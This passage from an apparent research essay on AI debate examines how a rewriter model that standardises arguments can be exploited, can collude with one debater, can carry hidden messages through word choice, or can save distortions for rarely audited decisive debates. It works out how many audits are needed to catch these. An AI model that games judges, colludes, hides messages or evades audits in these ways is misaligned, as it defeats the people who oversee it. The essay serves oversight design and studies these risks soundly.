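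The rewriter is another frozen model that debaters can exploit. If a frozen AI judge stands in for people during training, a phrase can help a debater win by exploiting either the judge or the rewriter. It can also exploit both, for example when the rewriter turns a harmless phrase into one that the judge overrates. If people judge the debates, the rewriter may be the easier target, because people differ from one another while a frozen rewriter tends to make the same mistake every time.

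Such a mistake could affect debates on many subjects. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues repeated their training with a fifth of the questions and concluded that learning to persuade the AI judge carries over to new questions more easily than learning to solve them. They suggest this is because a model's exploitable errors vary less between questions than the maths does.

In their closest test of standardisation, Alice had no opponent and had to write her solution as short numbered steps. Her accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary runs and then fell faster. They think that following the format took effort away from the maths. A separate rewriter would avoid this problem, since Alice could write as she liked. But the result shows that a tidy format alone does not protect an AI judge.

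### Retraining the rewriter

Designers who find wording that exploits the rewriter can retrain it to handle that wording correctly. Lyu and colleagues tested something similar by blocking individual patterns and repeating the training. In the two runs where they blocked the pattern that had won before, exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later, with a different pattern. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the AI judge accepted most often, and the earlier winning pattern won again.

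*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports the same problem with models trained to find loopholes in realistic regulations. The models kept adapting after the researchers closed each loophole. Regular retraining still helps. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied reward models, which learn to score answers in place of people. In simulations, retraining them each round made them harder to exploit, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the exploitation never disappeared.

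*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a model and its evaluator can develop shared shortcuts if they adapt to each other without outside correction. Designers should therefore retrain the rewriter on comparisons between original arguments and faithful rewrites, and not reward it based on verdicts. Rewarding both the rewriter and a debater for the same verdicts could also teach them to cooperate.

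Each retrained rewriter is a new model, so designers would have to repeat tests such as the side swap. The new rewriter might also present an old argument differently, so a change in verdicts after retraining could come from the rewriter rather than the debaters.

### Rotating several rewriters

Designers could instead keep several frozen rewriters and draw one at random for each debate. Let eᵢ be the amount by which an exploit raises a debater's chance of winning under rewriter i. With m rewriters, the average gain is

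(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₘ) / m.

If training rotates evenly among four rewriters, an exploit that adds 20 percentage points with only one of them adds 5 points on average, while an exploit that adds 20 points with all four still adds 20. Rotation therefore makes it less rewarding to exploit one rewriter's weaknesses, and pushes debaters towards exploiting weaknesses that the rewriters share.

In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the time before exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to how often a pattern earned a reward at the start. If rewriters behaved similarly, cutting an exploit's gain to a quarter would make it take about four times as long to appear, which could keep it out of a short training run.

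In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on models whose answers an AI judge scored against a list of criteria. They dropped a random part of the list at each training step and tracked quality using a stronger AI judge that played no part in training. The random variation slowed the reward hacking but did not stop it. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak when the criteria stayed fixed, 18.0 points when the researchers dropped about 30% of them, and 16.4 points when they dropped about half.

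They also found that the method worked better when it dropped similar criteria together, because otherwise a near-duplicate could keep rewarding the same trick. For the same reason, four rewriters built on one model may offer little more protection than one. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training AI agents, randomly changes the AI judge's prompt on each call so that a model cannot fit one fixed prompt. Designers could easily do the same with the rewriter's prompt, but weaknesses in the underlying model would remain.

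Using different model families may not be enough either. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on its own judgements of its maths answers, then showed the wrong answers to AI judges from three families. The share that all three accepted rose from 44% to 65%, although two of the families were not used in training. When Zhou rewarded the model only for answers that convinced all three, the share rose from 41% to 73%. A fourth AI judge, left out of the reward, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%.

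Zhou combined the AI judges instead of rotating them, and they all shared a bias towards plausible answers. Rewriters have a different task and may share fewer flaws. Wang found less overlap between model families, as the tricks learned against the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model hardly worked on a Llama model. But some rewriting flaws seem common, since most of the models Belem and colleagues tested raised the certainty of claims more often than they lowered it.

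Rotation also brings back some of the variation that standardisation was meant to remove. Suppose 80% of judges choose Alice after reading one rewriter's version of a debate and 40% after reading another's. Two judges then agree 60% of the time on average if they read the same version, but only 44% of the time if they read different versions. Giving every judge of a debate the same version avoids this extra disagreement, but the outcome then depends on which rewriter the designers drew.

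Both debaters in a debate should at least have the same rewriter, or one might win because its rewriter helped it more. If training compares several attempts at the same question, those attempts should share a rewriter too. Yang and colleagues scored all answers to a question on the same criteria for this reason. A possible compromise is to rotate rewriters during training and use one fixed rewriter, kept out of training, for the verdicts that people rely on. Those verdicts would be more consistent, but Zhou's fourth AI judge shows that keeping a model out of training does not protect it from weaknesses it shares with the models used in training.

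### Tracking accuracy on known answers

Because debate is zero-sum, the debaters' average reward stays the same whether they are becoming more accurate or more manipulative. Designers therefore need to test the debaters regularly on questions with known answers that they keep out of training.

Researchers can test whether the rewriter is the problem by showing some judges the rewrites and others the original arguments from the same debates.

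| Verdicts on the originals | Verdicts on the rewrites | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stay accurate | Become less accurate | The debaters are exploiting the rewriter |
| Become less accurate | Stay accurate | The originals have become misleading or hard to read, and the rewriter corrects this |
| Become less accurate | Become less accurate | The debaters have learned false arguments that work in either form |

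The third explanation is the least certain. Once judges stop reading the originals, nothing rewards debaters for making them readable to people. Verdicts on the originals could then get worse simply because the originals are harder to read, even while the debaters are also exploiting the rewriter.

The test questions need to be hard, because easy ones could miss the problem entirely. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, models exploited the AI judge only on hard questions, where they rarely earned a reward honestly and each successful trick counted for about 2.6 times as much. The test questions don't need to cover every subject the debaters discuss if exploits carry over between questions as easily as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues believe.

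Designers would need about 1,250 debates at each check to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 75% to 70%, which is expensive with human judges. Small test sets also mislead designers who use them to make improvements. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an AI judge whose developers adjusted its prompt until it agreed with people 80% of the time on 15 software projects. With the same prompt, the judge agreed with people only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. Designers who repeatedly adjust a rewriter to do well on the same test questions should expect a similar drop, so they need a second set reserved for the final check.

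## Coordination between debaters and the rewriter

Suppose Alice argues that Fiona stole the necklace, Bob argues that she didn't, and the rewriter keeps leaving out Bob's best premises. Alice may have learned to exploit the rewriter without any cooperation from it, but there are three other possible explanations:

- **Correlated bias:** Alice and the rewriter had similar training and misread the evidence in the same way.
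- **Collusion:** the two models act towards a shared aim, such as convincing the judge that Fiona is guilty.
- **A hidden channel:** Alice's text carries a message that people reading it do not see, and the rewriter responds to it.

Colluding models might use a hidden channel, but two copies of the same model might also collude without communicating, because each can predict what the other will do.

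Designers can partly tell the explanations apart by changing the rewriter's input. If the rewriter treats Bob just as badly when a person writes the case against Fiona, a mistaken belief is more likely than collusion with Alice. If the favouritism disappears when an unrelated model rewords Alice's turns first, her wording was the cause, though that wording may have been ordinary persuasion rather than a hidden message.

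### Opposed rewards and a third model

Debate is zero-sum, so the debaters can't increase their combined reward by colluding. Any arrangement that raises Alice's chance of winning lowers Bob's by the same amount, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out formally.

Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but noted that because nobody can define honesty in advance, the debaters could collude on statements that sound consistent but are false. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also warns that debaters have an incentive to collaborate once their rewards are no longer zero-sum.

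Opposed rewards do not guarantee opposed goals, however. Two copies of one model might share the goal of convincing the judge of a particular answer, regardless of what training rewards. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) acknowledges that its debate experiments assume the debaters compete, and that advanced agents might instead collaborate to deceive the judge. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced AI, argues that designers can naturally create conditions under which collusion is fragile, even among superintelligent systems. Critics reply that very capable systems will find ways to cooperate whenever they can benefit from it, and that a contest between only two systems is a weak safeguard.

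Opposed rewards may stop the debaters from colluding with each other, but the rewriter could still collude with one of them. Suppose the rewriter's help raises Alice's chance of winning from 50% to 65%. Bob's chance falls by 15 percentage points, but the rewriter loses nothing because its reward does not depend on the verdict. Alice and the rewriter can therefore gain as a pair, whereas Alice and Bob cannot, because any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. A rewriter that is indifferent to the verdict would have no reason to help Alice, but designers would be relying on that indifference to prevent collusion.

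A rewriter built from the same model as a debater is more likely to share that debater's preference for one answer. The rewriter can act on this preference because, unlike the debaters, it doesn't have to compete for the reward.

If the rewriter received equal shares of both debaters' rewards, its total would be the same whoever won, so it would still have nothing to lose by helping one debater. Rewarding it for faithful rewrites would give it something to lose, but this would work only as well as the designers' checks on whether the rewrites are faithful.

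The closest published discussion is by Buhl and colleagues, who worry that a model standing in for human judges might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. They suggest testing whether the model can deceive and plan well enough to do this, but leave open whether an argument based on such tests would work for a very capable model.

### Evidence of collusion in other games

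Nobody appears to have observed a rewriter colluding with a debater. The risk is inferred from the incentives, with some support from experiments on other games.

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, studied two four-player games, one of them a card game based on bluffing. They offered models either a secret channel to one other player or secret hints for both of them, and told the models that this was unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer that came with this warning, but both often accepted when neutral wording replaced it. In games between four small models, the allies coordinated against the other players.

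In these games, a pair could gain at the others' expense, as Alice and the rewriter could in a debate. But the researchers gave the models a way to collude, so the models did not have to find one. *Colosseum* (2026) tested something closer to spontaneous collusion by giving two agents a private channel without telling them to collude. About 58% of the models gained an advantage for the pair, but this figure counts any advantage above zero.

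### Messages in the choice of words

Alice and the rewriter would not need a private channel if they could communicate through the debate itself. Whenever a writer can express the same thing in several ways, the choice between them can carry information. The unit is the bit, the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Suppose each of 20 sentences has four acceptable wordings. Choosing one of four gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the whole text can carry up to

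20 × log₂ 4 = 40 bits.

The text has 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible versions, and a human reader might consider them all equivalent. The writer and the intended reader would still need a shared understanding of what the choices mean.

The limit is lower if the text has to look typical of its writer. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, use the standard measure of uncertainty, entropy, which for options with probabilities p is

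H = −Σ p log₂ p.

If a model normally uses one wording 85% of the time and each of the other three 5% of the time, H is about 0.85 bits per sentence, or 17 bits for the text. That is still far more than Alice needs, because she can tell the rewriter which side to help with a single bit.

Holland and colleagues show mathematically that this kind of channel can stay open even when every statement is accurate and the verdict is correct. A debater can often choose among several true claims, framings and orders without changing its chance of winning, and the information these choices reveal can build up over many rounds. An opponent whose only aim is to win has no reason to object to choices that do not affect the verdict. The researchers propose checking for persistent patterns across rounds, which limits the strategy they studied but gives the verifier more work.

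Standardisation can limit the information a debater passes to an AI judge through wording, because the rewriter replaces that wording. But the rewriter reads the original, and its own choices could carry information to any model that reads the rewrites. A canonical form, in which each claim has only one permitted wording, would reduce those choices. The table shows the choices that could remain in an invented case where the rewriter keeps 8 of a debater's 12 premises.

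| The rewriter's choice | Possible versions | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| One of four wordings for each of 20 sentences | About 1.1 trillion | 40 bits |
| The only permitted wording | 1 | 0 bits |
| Which 8 of the 12 premises to keep | 495 | 9 bits |
| The order of those 8 premises | 40,320 | 15 bits |

Requiring the rewriter to keep every premise in its original order would prevent it from omitting or reordering premises. But the rewriter would still decide what counts as a premise and which implicit premises to add, and the debater would still choose the content and order of its own argument. To preserve hedges, a canonical form also needs several levels of certainty, and the rewriter would have to choose among them. Designers can at least check that choice against the debater's words.

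### Traits that pass through faithful paraphrases

Text can also influence another model without either model intending it. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) builds on an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), in which a model instructed to love owls generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any sequences that referred to the trait and trained a copy of the model on the rest. The copy then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. This is called subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from apparently unrelated data. Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned behaviour could pass to a student in the same way.

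Gisler and colleagues used paraphrases instead of numbers, which makes their experiment more relevant to a rewriter. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and then to paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes, without distorting them. Another model scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and they kept only those that scored above 0.95. They then trained copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these. The copies' preference for dolphins was 19.1 points higher, and for eagles 11.1 points higher, than that of copies trained on paraphrases from a model that hadn't been told to love an animal. The increases for elephants and wolves were less than 3 points each, and there was no clear effect for owls.

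The preference for dolphins rose almost as much, by 18.1 points, when the sentences insulted dolphins. A second AI check rejected only about 2% of the accepted paraphrases on unrelated subjects, but no people rated how faithful they were to the originals. A rewrite can therefore pass a strict automatic check of its meaning and still carry a trait of the model that wrote it.

A common origin seems to matter because the trait is passed on as a shift in the model's internal activity. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts this activity in roughly one direction, and that training on the resulting text teaches the student a similar shift. Different models represent concepts differently, so the text teaches the shift much less effectively to an unrelated model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in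 Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports the effect in different model families and kinds of data, but each teacher and student shared a base model. Gisler and colleagues mention one report of transfer between different base models, but the text in that case still contained associations with the trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Blank et al., 2026) reports subliminal learning only with low-rank training methods such as LoRA, which adjust a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Most of the traits tested are simple preferences, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that researchers do not know how far an acquired trait generalises.

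Subliminal learning happens during training, so neither a human judge nor a frozen rewriter can pick up a trait this way by reading a debate. The risk arises when designers train one model to imitate another's text. For example, they might train a new rewriter on the old one's best rewrites and pass on a bias that no fidelity check had found. Training on examples written by people, or by an unrelated model, should make this less likely.

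### Choosing the rewriter

The easiest precaution is not to tell the rewriter which side's argument it is rewriting. In *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025), hiding who wrote each response reduced identity bias in debates between models. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models rated texts differently when told who wrote them.

However, an argument that Fiona had no key obviously comes from her defender. Designers could hide the question too, but the rewriter might then be unable to work out an unstated conclusion. A debater can also reveal its side on purpose, and a rewriter may recognise the debater's style. Evidence on whether models recognise their own writing is mixed. *Style, Not Self* (2026) cites one test in which GPT-4 succeeded 73.5% of the time and another that found no consistent ability across ten models.

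Paraphrasing the text before the rewriter reads it would hide only some of the clues to who wrote it. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 32 of 34 stories by writers it knew very well, and an average of 27.5 after a model paraphrased them. A short debate turn probably contains fewer clues than a story, but an extra paraphrase could distort the argument.

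A rewriter of different origin from the debaters should reduce self-preference, subliminal learning and any tendency of copies to cooperate, but it may still share the debaters' mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Some of this overlap may arise because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But models from the same developer agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.

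A rewriter from a different developer may still share the debaters' errors. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Designers should therefore use questions with known answers to measure which errors a candidate rewriter shares with the debaters.

Different models may also cooperate. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had inexpensive models from four providers set prices in a simulated market with four sellers and no communication. Mixing the models did not by itself reduce collusion, although markets with one model from each provider were less collusive than the average single-model market. This is weak evidence about debate, because all the sellers can gain from higher prices but two debaters cannot both win. Using a different model also requires designers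 to find a second capable model, test it separately and perhaps share confidential debates with another company.

A weaker rewriter would probably be worse at coordinating with a debater or understanding a hidden message, so Buhl and colleagues' argument from inability would be easier to make. But it might also misunderstand difficult arguments, which are the main reason for using debate. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it underrated those more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were mistaken. A weak rewriter might similarly "correct" a true but surprising premise, which would hurt an honest debater with a subtle case more than a dishonest one with a plausible falsehood. It might also be easier to exploit, as the smaller AI judges were in Wang's experiments. Choosing a weaker rewriter would mean accepting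 more errors of a familiar kind to guard against collusion that nobody has observed in this setting, so it makes sense only if tests show that the rewriter understands the arguments it will handle.

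## Whether judges notice a changed meaning

A judge who noticed a distortion could discount it, ask for a new rewrite or refuse to give a verdict. But a judge who sees only the rewrites has nothing to compare them with, and can suspect a distortion only if the debate stops making sense or a debater protests. If the judge also sees the originals, they can check the rewrites against them, but they then have to read the rhetoric that standardisation was meant to remove.

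Nobody appears to have tested either kind of judge in an AI debate. The closest evidence comes from courtrooms, surveys, medicine and scientific writing.

### When the judge sees only the rewrite

Judges can sometimes notice signs of a changed meaning. After the grammar edit that made two debaters seem to agree, for instance, a judge might wonder what they were arguing about. But the judge can't tell whether the rewriter or a debater caused the confusion, and a reply that misses the point looks like bad debating. If the rewriter drops a "probably", the judge sees no sign of the change, because the sentence reads just as well without it.

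Jurors who hear a witness through an interpreter are in a similar position. In her review *Themes and methodological issues in Court Interpreting research*, Hale describes her own analysis of 1,379 answers that Spanish-speaking witnesses gave in 17 Australian court cases. The English versions contained more hesitations and grammatical errors than the Spanish, but fewer hedges, repetitions and fillers. Some interpreters consistently made witnesses sound more fluent, and others less fluent. Interpreters also changed lawyers' questions. One lawyer in an American court asked, "You made a report about this incident, did you not?" The interpreter turned this into a neutral question about whether the witness had made a report.

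Experiments with mock jurors show that an interpreter's wording affects how they rate a witness. The linguist Susan Berk-Seligson presented the same Spanish testimony with two English interpretations, one that kept the witness's hedges and one that left them out. Jurors who heard the hedged version rated the witness significantly lower. *The impact of politeness in witness testimony* (Berk-Seligson, 2002) reports that keeping the witness's polite expressions had the opposite effect, making the witness seem more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy.

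Hale tested hedges, hesitations and fillers together. Witnesses seemed more credible, competent and intelligent in a polished interpretation that left these out than in the other versions. When the interpretation kept them, English speakers gave almost the same ratings as Spanish speakers gave the original testimony. An intermediary can therefore pass on both content and style without changing listeners' impression of the speaker much.

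These jurors rated witnesses and did not reach verdicts, so the effect on a debate could be smaller. The finding is still worrying because if a rewriter drops a debater's hedges, the debater claims more on the same evidence and may also seem more credible.

Some of Berk-Seligson's jurors understood Spanish, so they were like a judge who has both the original and the rewritten argument. Their ratings did not change significantly when the interpreter omitted hedges. When the interpreter omitted polite expressions, they rated the witness as less competent and intelligent, but not as less convincing or trustworthy. Access to the original seems to have given them some protection, although Hale suspects that they may have just listened to the Spanish and ignored the interpreter. A debate judge who read only the original arguments would be safe from manipulation by the rewriter, but would not benefit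 from standardisation.

### Comparing from memory

A judge might read the original arguments first and rely on memory to check the rewrites. People can be bad at noticing changes this way, even when the text concerns their own opinions. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for people's failure to notice that someone has replaced their choice with another.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. They then read three of the statements aloud and explained their ratings. By then, a hidden paper slip had come off the page, which reversed two of the statements. For example, a statement that governments ought to be forbidden from large-scale surveillance of email was changed to one that they ought to be permitted to do it.

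Participants detected just under half of the reversals, even counting suspicions they reported only afterwards. 69% missed at least one, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with stronger opinions on a statement noticed more often, but they still missed 31.4% of the reversals on statements they had given the most extreme ratings. Those who noticed a reversal almost never suspected a trick and instead thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. A judge who finds something odd in a rewrite may also assume the mistake was their own.

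*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used a task closer to judging a debate, because participants read unfamiliar texts that they had not written. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses, chose the better one and explained their choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps (95% interval 86.2 to 94.2), and 39 of the 50 detected none. Nine people who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so some judges may suspect a problem but not report it unless the designers ask them directly.

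Neither experiment warned participants about changes or let them look back at the original. A judge with both texts on the screen should be more likely to notice a change.

### Comparing side by side

Writers often approve altered versions of their own arguments, even though they should be especially good at spotting the changes. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then wrote its own version of each, working from the writer's paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating. The writers had to edit this version until it reflected their opinion. They changed only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly in minor ways, and preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases.

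Other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. The distortions were smaller but still clear when the model started from the writer's full paragraph, the condition most like paraphrase. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme.

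In a second experiment, 669 writers had to acknowledge a notice before editing, and some of the notices warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. None of the notices reliably changed how often people edited the text or preferred it. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of the risk probably does not explain the preference. But a person can believe that models exaggerate in general and still miss the exaggeration in a particular paragraph. Other writers may have noticed the exaggeration and accepted it because the prose was clearer. A judge would have less reason to make that trade.

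Tests with planted errors measure detection more directly. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary-care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the doctors did not correct the errors adequately. 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

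Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of AI-assisted clinical notes, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. But a clinician who took part in the consultation knows what the note should contain, whereas a judge knows a debater's argument only from the text. The review also warns that omissions are especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

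Showing judges the original text exposes them to its rhetoric. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, where rhetoric swayed the verdicts, only 11% of participants could identify which kind of rhetoric the debater had used. Judges who read the originals therefore can't be relied on to discount the rhetoric in them. Designers could reduce the exposure by letting judges look up single passages, particularly those that describe evidence. Participants who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. They may have been better judges anyway, so the difference does not show that directing people to the evidence would help.

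### Judges who expect a faithful rewrite

A judge who has already read the rewrite does not read the original with an open mind. Recchia and colleagues studied confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs, in 106 freelancers who checked answers from GPT-4. The 48 questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Each had two possible answers, and participants knew the model was usually but not always right. They read its answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

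On average, this research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less than when the answer was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. Their final accuracy was about 74%, while someone who always accepted the model's answer would have scored 75%.

A judge could make the same mistake with a rewrite. Suppose the original says that Fiona "could have gone" into the bedroom and the rewrite says that she "went". A judge looking for support finds Fiona, the bedroom and the right time in both texts, and concludes that the rewrite is accurate. To catch the change, the judge would have to look for differences between the texts.

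Asking the rewriter to suggest what judges should check might not help. Half of the participants in the experiment also received research questions written by GPT-4, and they did no better than the rest. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. The experiment used difficult specialist questions and had no opposing debater, so judges might do better when they only have to compare two short texts.

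It is safer to have the rewrites compared with the originals by an auditor, a second person who does not decide the debate. The auditor can read persuasive originals without this affecting the verdict, and can read each original first, before the rewrite has created any expectations. But designers still need to know how reliably auditors notice a change of meaning.

### When annotators disagree about meaning

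Wu, Ho and colleagues tested this in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (October 2026). (This is not the Wu who wrote *Aligning to Illusions*.) They had a model rewrite claims from scientific papers and told it not to alter the factual content. Some instructions asked for a more cautious tone or for wording that would impress reviewers, while others asked the model to insert a single word. Four language-technology researchers from the team then compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals, side by side and with the changed words highlighted. They did not know which instruction the model had followed.

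In 81.8% of their 391 judgements, which covered 282 claims, the annotators said the rewrite had kept the meaning. The figure ranged from 74.5% for rewrites meant to impress reviewers to 90.0% for those with one added decorative word, such as "noteworthy". For the two cautious conditions, the researchers had first excluded rewrites that put a hedge next to a number or comparison, so the full set probably contained more changes in meaning.

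The annotators agreed that changes were uncommon, but not about which claims had changed. Two annotators judged each of 109 claims, and they agreed on 78.9% of them. That sounds high, but 83% of their judgements were "preserved", so two people who gave that answer at random 83% of the time would agree on

0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 71.8%

of claims. A statistic called kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the annotators achieved:

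κ = (0.789 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718) ≈ 0.25.

A second statistic, AC1, estimates chance agreement differently when one answer is much more common, and gives 0.71 for the same data. Wu and colleagues take this as substantial agreement. Both figures are correct, but AC1 mostly reflects agreement about the many unchanged claims. The published percentages imply that both annotators found a change in 7 claims and only one did in 23, so when one annotator reported a change, the other usually disagreed.

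Annotators also differed in strictness, with the most lenient finding a change in 4.7% of cases and the strictest in 32.7%. If a rewriter is reported to distort 5% of arguments, that figure may therefore depend as much on the annotators as on the rewriter. To compare two rewriters, designers need the same people to check both, ideally on the same arguments. They should also report disputed cases separately, because a majority vote would make a label look certain even when annotators disagreed.

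The definition of a change matters too. Under this experiment's guidelines, "approximately 20% better" counted as a change from "20% better", because some evidence would fit one claim but not the other. "Arguably outperforms" counted as equivalent to "consistently outperforms" because the difference was considered one of tone, though in a debate it could decide who wins. A benchmark for debate should instead count a change only if it could affect the answer to the question under debate. That might also reduce disagreement among annotators, who could ignore harmless changes but would have to understand the whole argument.

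Automated comparison does not avoid the problem, because designers need human labels to validate it, and AI judges in *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) struggled to recognise changed meanings in dialogue summaries.

### How many rewrites an auditor must check

Suppose a rewriter distorts 2% of its rewrites, and an auditor catches half of the distorted ones they examine. Each randomly chosen rewrite then has a 1% chance of revealing a distortion, and the chance of finding at least one among n rewrites is

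1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.5)ⁿ = 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one distortion, the auditor must check about ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298 rewrites. On average, six of those contain a distortion, and the auditor misses three of the six.

The number depends heavily on the auditor's skill. In the table, the 30% row roughly matches the share of doctors who dealt adequately with the planted errors, and the 9% row uses the detection rate from the choice-blindness experiment with AI responses. Those tasks differ from auditing, so the rows show only a range.

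| Share of distortions the auditor catches | Rewrites to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 100% | 148 |
| 50% | 298 |
| 30% | 498 |
| 9% | 1,663 |

An audit that finds nothing is equally hard to interpret. If an auditor who catches half of all distortions finds none in 298 checks, the designers can be fairly confident that the rate of distortion is below 2%. If the auditor catches only 9% of them, the same result is compatible with a rate of about 11%. Designers can estimate an auditor's skill by planting known distortions among the rewrites, provided the planted distortions are as subtle as the real ones.

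Auditors also raise false alarms. If they flagged rewrites as often as the annotators in the claim-rewriting study, the most lenient auditor would flag about 14 of the 298 rewrites and the strictest about 97. Someone would then have to decide which of the flagged rewrites had changed the argument.

### Distortions saved for decisive debates

An auditor's chance of finding a distortion in a random sample depends on how common distortions are, not on how much harm they do. Suppose 1% of debates are decisive, perhaps because they concern whether a new AI system is safe to release. The rewriter distorts 10% of the rewrites in those debates and none elsewhere, so the overall rate is 0.1%. If the auditor again catches half of the distorted rewrites checked, 298 random checks give only a 14% chance of catching one. A 95% chance would take about 5,990 checks.

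If the auditor checks only rewrites from decisive debates, about 58 are enough. Designers should therefore examine important debates much more often than others. They should also choose the sample after the rewriting is finished, so that the rewriter cannot behave differently on the rewrites they will check.

This works only if the designers can identify the decisive debates. They may know which questions have serious consequences, but a debate can also be decisive because the arguments are so evenly balanced that one word changes the verdict. Errors in close cases can be especially damaging when verdicts become training data. Wu reversed 30% of the labels used to train a small reward model. Reversing labels on the clearest choices flipped 23% of the model's preferences, compared with 40% for the closest choices.

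Designers could look for close debates by checking where judges disagreed, but audits also need to include some unanimous verdicts, because a distortion that misleads every judge can make a close debate look one-sided.

For the most important questions, the designers may have to check every rewrite. If each auditor catches half of the distortions, adding a second auditor would reduce the share missed from half to a quarter, provided the two make independent mistakes. But a change subtle enough to escape one careful reader is more likely than average to escape another.

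## Round-trip and entailment checks

Human auditors are expensive and miss many changes of meaning, so designers would like software to check every rewrite. A round-trip check translates a standardised argument back into ordinary language and tests whether it still means the same as the original. An entailment check tests whether the original and the rewrite imply each other. Researchers have tried both mainly on laws, computer programs and mathematics, where the wording is more precise than in most debates.

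### The round trip step by step

Amrollahi and colleagues, whose work on Texas laws provided earlier examples of mistranslated exceptions, use a four-step round trip. Let x be the original sentence.

1. **Formalise:** a model translates x into a formula y.
2. **Translate back:** a model that sees only y describes it in English, as x′.
3. **Formalise again:** a model that sees only x′ translates it into a second formula, y′.
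4. **Compare:** a solver tests whether y and y′ are equivalent.

The solver looks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. Suppose y means that everyone on a drug recovers faster, and y′ means that everyone on the drug who has healthy kidneys recovers faster. If a patient with kidney disease takes the drug and recovers no faster, y is false but y′ can still be true, so the solver reports a difference. If no such situation exists, the formulas are equivalent.

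The comparison works only if both formulas use the same vocabulary. A solver treats "recovers" and "gets better" as unrelated predicates unless someone links them. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore drafted a list of predicates by hand, extended it with a model, corrected it, and gave the models the resulting fixed list of close to 200. Designers would need a similar list for each debate, and a concept missing from the list would be lost before the check began.

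### How "most" becomes "all" and still passes

The round trip can miss a serious error even when most of its steps work perfectly.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Debater's sentence | Most patients on this drug recover faster. |
| Formalise | ∀x (D(x) → F(x)) |
| Translate back | All patients on this drug recover faster. |
| Formalise again | ∀x (D(x) → F(x)) |
| Compare | Equivalent |

The first step changed the claim because first-order logic cannot express "most". The next two steps were accurate, so the check passed. The solver compares y′ with y but never compares either formula with x. If steps 2 and 3 always preserve meaning, y′ is equivalent to y no matter what y is, so the solver cannot detect any mistake in step 1.

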